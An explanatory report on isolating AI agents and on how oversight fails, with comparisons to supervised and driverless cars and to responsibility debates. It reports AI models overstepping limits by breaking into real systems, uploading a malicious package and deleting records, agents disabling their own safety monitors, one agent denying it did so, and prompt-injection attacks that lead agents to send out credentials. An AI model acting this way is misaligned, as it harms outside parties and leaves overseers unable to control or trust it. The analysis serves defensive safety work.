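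A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program that takes complete control of it still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the simulation, before it can access the real computer. A virtual machine provides stronger separation than a sandbox that uses the real computer's operating system, but it takes longer to start.

Network limits control which computers the agent can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that file limits and network limits depend on each other. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out any secret file it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and then reach the network.

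The last layer keeps credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, out of the agent's reach. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent gets a credential that works only with a proxy, a program that relays its requests. The proxy checks each request, for example to make sure that the agent is changing only its assigned part of the project, and then attaches the real credential. The invoice office could use the same design. A payment service would hold the bank password, and the agent would send the service only a supplier number and an amount. The agent couldn't leak the password, whether through a user's carelessness, an attacker's trick or its own search for a shortcut.

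Anthropic tested what happens without these limits in an internal security exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. The prompt included instructions to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

An automatic reviewer that checks actions against the user's wishes would have had little reason to block the theft, because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the instruction too. Only limits on file and network access would have reliably stopped the theft.

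### Three designs from one company

Anthropic isolates each of three products differently. Its Claude chatbot runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a container that lasts only for the session. Claude Code works in a sandbox on the developer's computer and asks for approval when it needs to do something outside the sandbox. Claude Cowork runs code in a sealed virtual machine on the user's computer.

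| | Short-lived container | Sandbox with approvals | Sealed virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast radius | One session's temporary files on Anthropic's servers | The project folder, plus anything the user approves | The folders the user shares, plus any services the user connects |
| Usefulness | Calculations and new files, but no access to the user's own folders | Software development with the user's own files and tools | Office work on the user's own files |
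| Demand on the user | None | Must understand commands well enough to judge exceptions | Must choose what to share, but doesn't have to judge commands |

Anthropic matches the strength of the isolation to how well the user can judge whether a command is dangerous. A developer can often tell, although professional testers in Anthropic's own experiment usually approved dangerous commands. An office worker may not understand the command at all, so asking for approval would add little protection.

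The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine. No program outside it could grant an exception, so neither a persuasive attacker nor a tired user could get a command to run outside. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem, and kept running code inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits what the agent's code can reach.

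Anthropic also moved some connectors, the programs that link Claude to other software, out of the virtual machine. Some need to work with databases or other programs on the user's computer, and they were hard to inspect inside the virtual machine. An administrator now has to decide which connectors to trust.

The container would be the safest of the three designs for the invoice agent, but the agent couldn't pay anyone without a connection to the bank. A virtual machine with access to the invoice folder and a separate payment service would be more useful. The firm would then depend on the payment service's limits, because a virtual machine can't check whether a supplier is genuine.

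### Fewer prompts inside a tighter boundary

Anthropic found that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The reduction might also help people pay attention to the prompts that remain, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

A tighter boundary also justifies looser supervision, because asking for approval prevents less damage. In the earlier example of a command that could cause $10,000 of damage, asking cost $1 and prevented an average of $1.70 of damage. If a sandbox limits the damage to $500 of lost work, asking prevents an average of less than nine cents, so the agent should proceed without approval, even though its judgment is no better.

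For this reason, Anthropic offers developers a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run unattended. The 84% figure measures interruptions, though, and doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented. The agent can still damage anything inside the boundary. If a developer has no backup of the project folder, the loss could still be large, and a payment that the firm's systems allow is as hard to recover as before.

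### How boundaries fail

Allowing an agent to contact a server can give it more access than its designers intended. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its network filter allowed that traffic. An outside report showed that a malicious file could get Claude to send the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The filter checked the destination but not whose account would receive the files.

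Anthropic now treats approval of a destination as permission to use every function the agent can reach there. It fixed the fault by allowing only requests that carry the session's own credential. The invoice office could make the same mistake by approving its email provider's servers without limiting the recipients. The agent could then email any customer of that provider, including a fraudster.

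The filter was also software that Anthropic had written itself. Hypervisors and other standard security components have withstood attackers for many years, and they held up in all three products. Anthropic concludes that developers should be most suspicious of the parts they build around these standard components.

Other faults came from the order of Claude Code's startup steps. Three reports between mid-2025 and January 2026 described ways for a project's files to run commands before the user had agreed to trust the project, when the boundary protecting the computer was not yet in place. Anthropic changed the order so that Claude Code now processes those files only after the user consents.

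Isolation can also prevent defenders from seeing an attack. Many firms run security software that looks for suspicious activity on employees' computers, but it can't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve the agent's activity logs afterwards to investigate an incident, but this may be too late to stop it. A firm that isolates an agent therefore also needs monitoring inside the boundary.

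Anthropic expects harder problems as agents keep more information between sessions. Closing a short-lived container destroys any hidden instructions left in it, but if an attacker gets instructions into an agent's permanent memory, the agent may read them again every time it starts.

### Models told that the internet wasn't there

Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of them on July 30. Anthropic found the fourth, from January, in a later search.

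An outside company had built all four tests as "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model received an invented scenario and had to find secret information on a target machine. Its instructions stated it had no internet access, but the company had left the connection open by mistake. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public collection from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

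Anthropic reran the model from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it was willing to act recklessly to finish.

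In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data and deleted records. In reruns with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it realised they were real, but it continued in most reruns started from points in its record. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task.

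Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. Telling the models they had no internet access was as weak a barrier as Replit's code freeze, and it may have done harm by giving them a reason to treat real systems as fake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now tells outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the connection is open, so it avoids giving the model a false description that may lead it to misunderstand everything else it finds.

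Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence. Testers must now verify the isolation before every evaluation and let the model try to escape it under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They must also check that the task can be solved, because agents look for other routes when it can't. A new monitor blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

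Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three July incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour, and auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of the three incidents. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. Several layers of safeguards give less protection than they appear to if they all rely on the same misleading evidence.

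Isolation also can't prevent harm through access that people deliberately grant. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions over an internet connection that the testers had opened on purpose.

### Escapes at OpenAI

The agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July had used a previously unknown flaw to escape from a sandbox during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They also broke into Hugging Face's systems. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that agents that should have been isolated from each other could all use one internal service for fetching software, and that they used it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. As with Claude Cowork's filter, a connection that the designers had allowed for one purpose could also be used for others.

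On September 20, a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network filter and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the model continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually.

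OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It blocked the escape route in two independent layers and said it would start a new training run instead of continuing with the model involved. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again.

AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two more cases that followed soon after the pause. On October 3, an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol turned off security alerts while repairing a testing system. It had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, an agent using GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one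 of the agents denied what it had done. In several other cases, agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

OpenAI doesn't know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade oversight. Whether people can trust the models depends heavily on the answer, but in either case the immediate fix is to prevent agents from changing the software that monitors them, just as the invoice agent shouldn't be able to edit its own payment limit.

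### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because, it says, it can't yet count on a model's training alone to prevent harm. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, three barriers surround them: a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary around the whole group of computers. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these barriers.

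OpenAI monitors everything these models produce during research. If a model reaches the internet, the monitoring system alerts the security team and automatically stops the job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the Control Room fails. The central system acts on the computers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher's program having a working stop button.

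This addresses the failed shutdown in September. If the monitor had taken the full 15 minutes, the person another three and the new system 35 seconds, the model would have stopped in under 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Most of the delay would come from detecting the problem. Even 35 seconds is too long for actions such as bank transfers, so a fast stop doesn't replace limits on what the agent can reach.

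Once OpenAI's employees start using a model for their work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its Slack messages. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Strict isolation would prevent much of the work, so OpenAI relies more on the model's training, automatic reviewers and monitoring. A model must pass a safety review before this stage and another before public release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should also have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because new abilities can make evidence from earlier models outdated.

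### Whether isolation will hold

Most of these failures came from mistakes that engineers know how to prevent, such as an open connection, a shared service or a monitor that the agent could edit. Better models may therefore be manageable if developers build the boundaries carefully. But developers run these systems so often that even rare faults matter. Suppose a boundary fails independently in one run out of 100,000. Over the 141,000 records Anthropic first searched, the chance of at least one failure would be

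1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁴¹'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 76%.

A second barrier that failed independently one time in 100 would reduce this to about 1.4%. This is a strong argument for several layers, but real failures may not be independent. Several barriers may share one faulty service, and an agent that finds one flaw can use what it learns to look for the next. A fault in a test's configuration can affect every run that uses that configuration.

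More capable models make fewer simple mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete an ordinary task. Newer models may be less inclined to do harm. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these results may not carry over to real systems, and 30% is still far too high to rely on the models' good behaviour instead of isolation.

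In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harmful AI behaviour that the developers didn't intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company had rated this risk as very low in February. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October, and its review gives some evidence about how much the safeguards contribute.

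In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

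The review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but METR says the company removed nothing and that the conclusions didn't change. The review covers Anthropic's whole argument about misalignment, so it doesn't show how likely any particular sandbox is to fail. If the risk is low mainly because models can't yet do enough damage, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too.

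In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its defences would prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, undetected misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere. The report also lists sudden changes in models' abilities or behaviour as a limitation of its assessment.

People may also loosen a system's limits before any model escapes them. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. It now grants that access routinely because the agents are more useful with it. In April it held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the potential damage too great, but it expects to release models with similar abilities more widely as safeguards improve.

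## What supervised and driverless cars show

Software agents are too new to have a long safety record, but supervised and driverless cars have both been on the road for years. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, so the person in the driver's seat must watch the road. A Waymo robotaxi is a Level 4 system. It drives with nobody at the wheel, but only in areas and conditions the company has chosen in advance. Companies running either kind must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

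### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator in the driver's seat was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

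| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects the woman, but never correctly identifies her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could now be expected to see her |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
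| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. This operator glanced at a phone for five seconds, looked up with one second left, and used nearly all of that second before she began to turn the wheel. At 45 mph, a car travels 20 metres in one second. The crash shows how small the margin can be, but a single case can't show how long people usually need to regain control.

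The operator had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven this route 73 times with the software in control. During the fatal trip she was streaming a television show, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause, and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also found that people miss more failures when a system rarely fails.

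Uber relied almost entirely on the operator to prevent a crash. Its software held back emergency braking to avoid false alarms and left her to deal with the danger. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because of possible radar interference. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British test on a closed course, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

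When Uber resumed testing, it put a second operator back in the car, left the Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera system that sends an alert if the driver looks away for several seconds. The second operator and the camera system still rely on people, but Uber no longer counted on one person to pay attention unaided.

### Supervised Teslas

A Tesla owner has much the same job as Uber's operator, but without the three weeks of training. Handing over to the owner also works only if the software detects that it needs help. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) described the federal investigations that were open in July. One began with crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. NHTSA had upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a step that could lead to a recall of 3.2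 million cars.

A second investigation, opened in 2025, covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the technology. These led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. Over the past decade, NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations into crashes involving Tesla's self-driving or driver-assistance systems. More than a dozen of those crashes were fatal.

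In June a Tesla in Katy, Texas, left a residential street at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Federal investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A driver who can correct the software's mistakes can also override it and cause a crash.

The investigations identify ways that supervision fails, but they don't show that a supervised Tesla is more dangerous than an ordinary car. None of these numbers is a crash rate, and nobody can tell whether 58 incidents is a lot without knowing how many miles people drove with the software on.

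### Waymo's crash record

The evidence on Waymo is better, because the company publishes its driverless mileage. *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. The researchers left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate at the time. They read every crash report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police.

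Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, using methods from its peer-reviewed papers. The latest version covers data through June 2026. The intervals below for Waymo's figures are based on its crash counts and treat the human crash rate as exact, so they are slightly too narrow.

| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
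|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

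The two sources report similar reductions in injuries, but their injury rates for human drivers differ by a factor of 2.5. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues instead remove Waymo's minor crashes. The choice of method matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human injury rate at 6.71 per million miles and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The reduction there is 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by theirs, over different periods.

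Seven of the 64 Waymo crashes in the Teoh study were of unknown severity. If all seven caused injuries, Waymo's injury rate would rise to 0.42, still 72% below the human rate. The absence of deaths in the study is much weaker evidence of safety. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes.

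Waymo's cars also rarely run into other vehicles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. This comparison doesn't need mileage data, so it can include every US operator. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, though the interval (from 65% less to 3% more) just includes no difference. This suggests that the lower ratio for driverless cars isn't the result of them braking so abruptly that people run into them.

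### Why the two designs are hard to compare

Comparing Waymo's rates with Tesla's list of investigations does not establish that driverless cars are safer than supervised ones, partly because the cars drive on different roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the Teoh study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Teslas also use motorways, where speeds are higher but there are no crossings or pedestrians.

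Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent gap in crash severity between driverless cars and human drivers. Having fewer people to injure is a real benefit if the empty trips replace trips by human drivers, but not if they add traffic.

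Reporting rules distort the comparison too. Until June 2025, operators of driverless cars had to report almost any contact, while people leave over half of all crashes unreported. Towing is a poor measure of severity, because companies tow a robotaxi whenever it can't resume driving by itself. Companies also record driverless cars differently. For the type of operator, Waymo entered "none" and Cruise, a former rival, entered "remote", so a researcher who counted only "none" would be studying almost only Waymo.

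The companies also write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. When Jang used a language model to analyze the companies' descriptions, its output matched the contact records in only seven of those crashes. Anyone who judges an agent by its operator's account of an incident may have the same problem.

The most useful test would compare the same cars with and without a person at the wheel. Teoh and colleagues had 211 reports of crashes with a driver in the vehicle, but Waymo publishes no mileage for supervised driving, and no national rule requires it to. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes the nearest substitute, a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90%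 fewer injury claims than people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance. But most driver assistance is much simpler than Tesla's, so the study doesn't test supervised self-driving.

### Keeping a driverless car inside its domain

Waymo's figures apply only to the places and conditions in which its cars drive. A geofence, a boundary on the map that the car may not cross, limits where it can drive. Engineers can check this limit exactly, because the car only has to compare its position with the map. Conditions such as heavy rain or a failing sensor can change during a trip, so the car must also monitor its surroundings and its own equipment.

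In an unclear situation, the software can contact a person. Waymo's "fleet response" agents answer questions from the car (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). The software keeps driving during this remote assistance. In remote driving, a person would control the steering and brakes from a distance, and a delayed or broken connection could cause a crash.

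When a Level 4 car can't safely continue, it makes a stable stop, known as a minimal risk condition. It must do this without human help, because the problem may be a lost connection.

Stopping is a good fallback only if the car understands its situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her while trying to pull over. Teoh and colleagues say the dragging probably injured her further. Staying still was the safest action here, although pulling over is normally safer than blocking a lane. Cruise ended its driverless operations that month.

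### A wrong answer about a school bus

On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out while it picked up children. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

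The software had correctly stopped the car and sent a human reviewer the right question, but the reviewer answered it incorrectly. Without that answer, the car would have stayed stopped for longer. The investigators haven't yet explained the mistake. It may have come from a poor view, haste or inattention, and each would need a different remedy.

Other incidents began with a software fault that could make Waymo's cars slow or stop for a school bus and then drive past it. Waymo found the fault and updated the software on November 17, 2025, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo formally recalled 3,067 cars in December, but the violations continued, and the district had documented 23 by late January (Education Week, 2026).

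Human drivers do this too. Five other vehicles illegally passed the same bus on January 12, and School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, notes that people committed the vast majority of the district's thousands of violations that school year. Without data on miles driven near stopped buses, nobody can say whether Waymo's cars were worse. But the crash rates above leave out violations that don't lead to a crash, including the one on January 12. A firm that counted only fraudulent payments would similarly overlook an agent that kept skipping its checks but happened not to make a fraudulent payment.

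### When every car asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a third of San Francisco, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Mobile networks also failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

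Such a backlog can grow quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them takes about eight people, so a staff of 20 can easily keep up. Now suppose a power cut makes each car ask a question after every five minutes of driving. The 20 assistants can answer 2,400 questions an hour, so each car gets an answer every 25 minutes on average. It spends five of those minutes driving and 20 waiting.

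Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Stopping to request help was sensible for each car, but hundreds of stopped cars can block a fire engine. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants who treat each car separately may not be able to clear the jam. Waymo eventually instructed the fleet to pull over and park. It later began updating its cars with more information about regional power cuts, Smart Cities Dive reported.

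A company with many AI agents could run into the same problem. If a supplier's website changes, every agent that uses it may stop and ask for help at the same time. Staffing for the average number of requests would leave most of those agents waiting. The company needs a plan for such surges. It could let one person answer the same question for every agent, but a wrong answer would then affect them all.

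### Does more autonomy mean more risk?

Waymo's driverless cars crash far less often than people driving themselves, so risk doesn't rise steadily with autonomy as a general rule in driving. This comparison doesn't show that removing the supervisor made the cars safer. Good performance may have led to the autonomy, because Waymo removes the driver only when it judges the software ready. The company also chose the roads and equipped its cars with sensors that most cars lack.

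The level of autonomy alone predicts little. Cruise and Waymo both ran Level 4 cars in San Francisco, but Cruise had to stop. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's cars had caused, or may have caused, 22% of their 41 reportable driverless crashes, compared with 16% of 64 for Waymo's. With so few crashes, that difference could easily be chance, and Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a proper crash rate.

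The Tempe crash suggests that a supervised car may be most dangerous when its software is good enough for the supervisor to relax but still makes dangerous mistakes. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and the supervisor, who has learned not to trust it, catches 99% of them. One gets through every 100,000 miles. If the software becomes ten times better but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 80%, one gets through every 50,000 miles, which doubles the risk. With enough further improvement, the risk would fall again even if the supervisor caught nothing. Nobody has measured this pattern on real roads, and if the supervisor's catch rate fell only to 95%, the car would be safer than before.

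### What carries over to software agents

The lesson from Tempe applies best to agents that act while a person watches. A finance manager who has an off-switch and occasionally glances at the invoice agent's log is in the same position as Uber's operator. At an approval gate, the manager doesn't have to react within two seconds, and holding a payment for an hour is usually much safer than stopping a car in traffic. The school bus case in Austin is more like an approval gate, because the system waited for a person's answer and the answer was still wrong.

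Waymo's success is harder to transfer to software agents. A car has only a few basic actions, such as steering and braking, its engineers know how it moves, and streets change slowly enough to map. A software agent, by contrast, may get a new tool every month, and the same command can be harmless in one project and disastrous in another. An agent with a narrow job, such as paying known suppliers, resembles a robotaxi in a mapped district more closely than a general coding agent does.

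Evidence also accumulates much faster on the road than in the invoice office. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Waymo has driven 19 times that distance. The invoice office handles 2,400 invoices a year, and if one in 500 is fraudulent, the agent processes about five fraudulent invoices a year. It would have to stop 29 in a row before the firm could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten. That would take six years, and the firm would probably replace the model several times in that period. Planting fake fraudulent invoices would speed this up, provided they resembled real ones.

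Even a long record of an agent checking invoices would be less reassuring than Waymo's driving record, because fraudsters adapt. Waymo's cars mostly face bad weather and other drivers' mistakes, whereas fraudsters change their methods when an attempt fails. In Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, attackers did far better once they could adapt. An agent may therefore miss a far larger share of fraudulent invoices next year than it did last year, even if neither the agent nor the firm has changed.

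## Who is accountable when a person approves, and when nobody does

If the invoice agent pays €8,400 to a fraudster, someone has to explain how it happened, someone may deserve blame, and someone has to bear the loss. These may be three different people. Supporters of required approval expect whoever clicked "approve" to answer for the payment, because that person could have refused it. They assume that an approver can fairly be held accountable for a payment, and that nobody can be if no person approved it.

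### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody may be answerable comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People can fairly answer for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict it.
2. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict.
3. So neither of them can fairly answer for what it does.

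Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge. Blaming the machine wouldn't help, since it can't pay compensation or learn from punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the gap as a matter of degree: the less people can control a technology or intervene in it, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible. If so, approval should narrow the gap, because it gives a person another chance to intervene.

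The first premise is the weakest. People often answer for harm they couldn't predict in detail. An employer pays when its delivery driver carelessly hits a parked car, even though it couldn't have predicted that accident. The finance manager can't predict which invoice will fool the agent, but knew that fraudsters would try and connected the agent to the bank account anyway. We can fairly blame the manager for taking a bad risk, even if the manager never intended that payment. The argument is stronger when nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm, or when many people contributed to it through small, reasonable decisions.

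### The hundredth payment of the day

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out two conditions for keeping someone responsible. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, notes that the term came from the debate over autonomous weapons and has since spread to other systems. The conditions are:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
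- **Tracing.** People can trace what the system does back to at least one person, involved in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and knows that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

Approval is not part of either condition. Suppose the firm requires approval for every payment, and the agent submits 120 of them on the last working day of the month. Checking each one properly takes three minutes, so checking them all would take six hours. The manager has one hour, or 30 seconds per payment. The hundredth request is the packaging supplier's €8,400 invoice with the new bank account.

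The test for tracking is whether changing one fact would change the outcome. If the manager would have clicked "approve" even for a fraudster's account, the approval didn't track the firm's reason for having an approver. A rule that blocks any account added in the past 30 days does track that reason, at least roughly, and it works with nobody watching.

The tracing condition has a different problem here. The manager's name is on the approval, so the manager expects to be blamed. But the manager may not know that text inside an invoice can mislead the agent, or that the agent wrote the summary on the screen. The contractor who set the agent up knows both but will never hear about this payment. So there may be no single person who both understands the system and expects to answer for it.

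The first payment of the day might pass both tests, even though the same manager approved it by pressing the same button. An unattended agent could also pass them if someone who understood its weaknesses set its limits and accepted responsibility for them. Approval is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control.

The conditions are hard to apply strictly because they do not specify how much a person has to understand. Requiring complete understanding would disqualify everyone, since nobody can fully explain why a language model proposes one payment rather than another. If it were enough to know that the agent sometimes makes mistakes, almost anyone would qualify. A sensible standard for the invoice office lies between these and probably includes knowing the main ways people deceive such agents.

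### Blame without control

An approver who can't judge the requests may weaken accountability, because blame falls on the approver instead of on people who had more control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

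In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of Elish's cases, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the system had sent the command to close the valve, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They received much of the blame, although other people had designed the light. After the Uber crash in Tempe, the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. She was at fault for watching television, but Uber had chosen to depend on her alone.

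Elish worked from a few well-documented accidents, so nobody knows how often this happens. Civil law also gives employees some protection, since an employer usually pays for their careless mistakes. The manager who approved the hundredth payment would probably not have to repay the €8,400, and is more at risk of losing their job or reputation.

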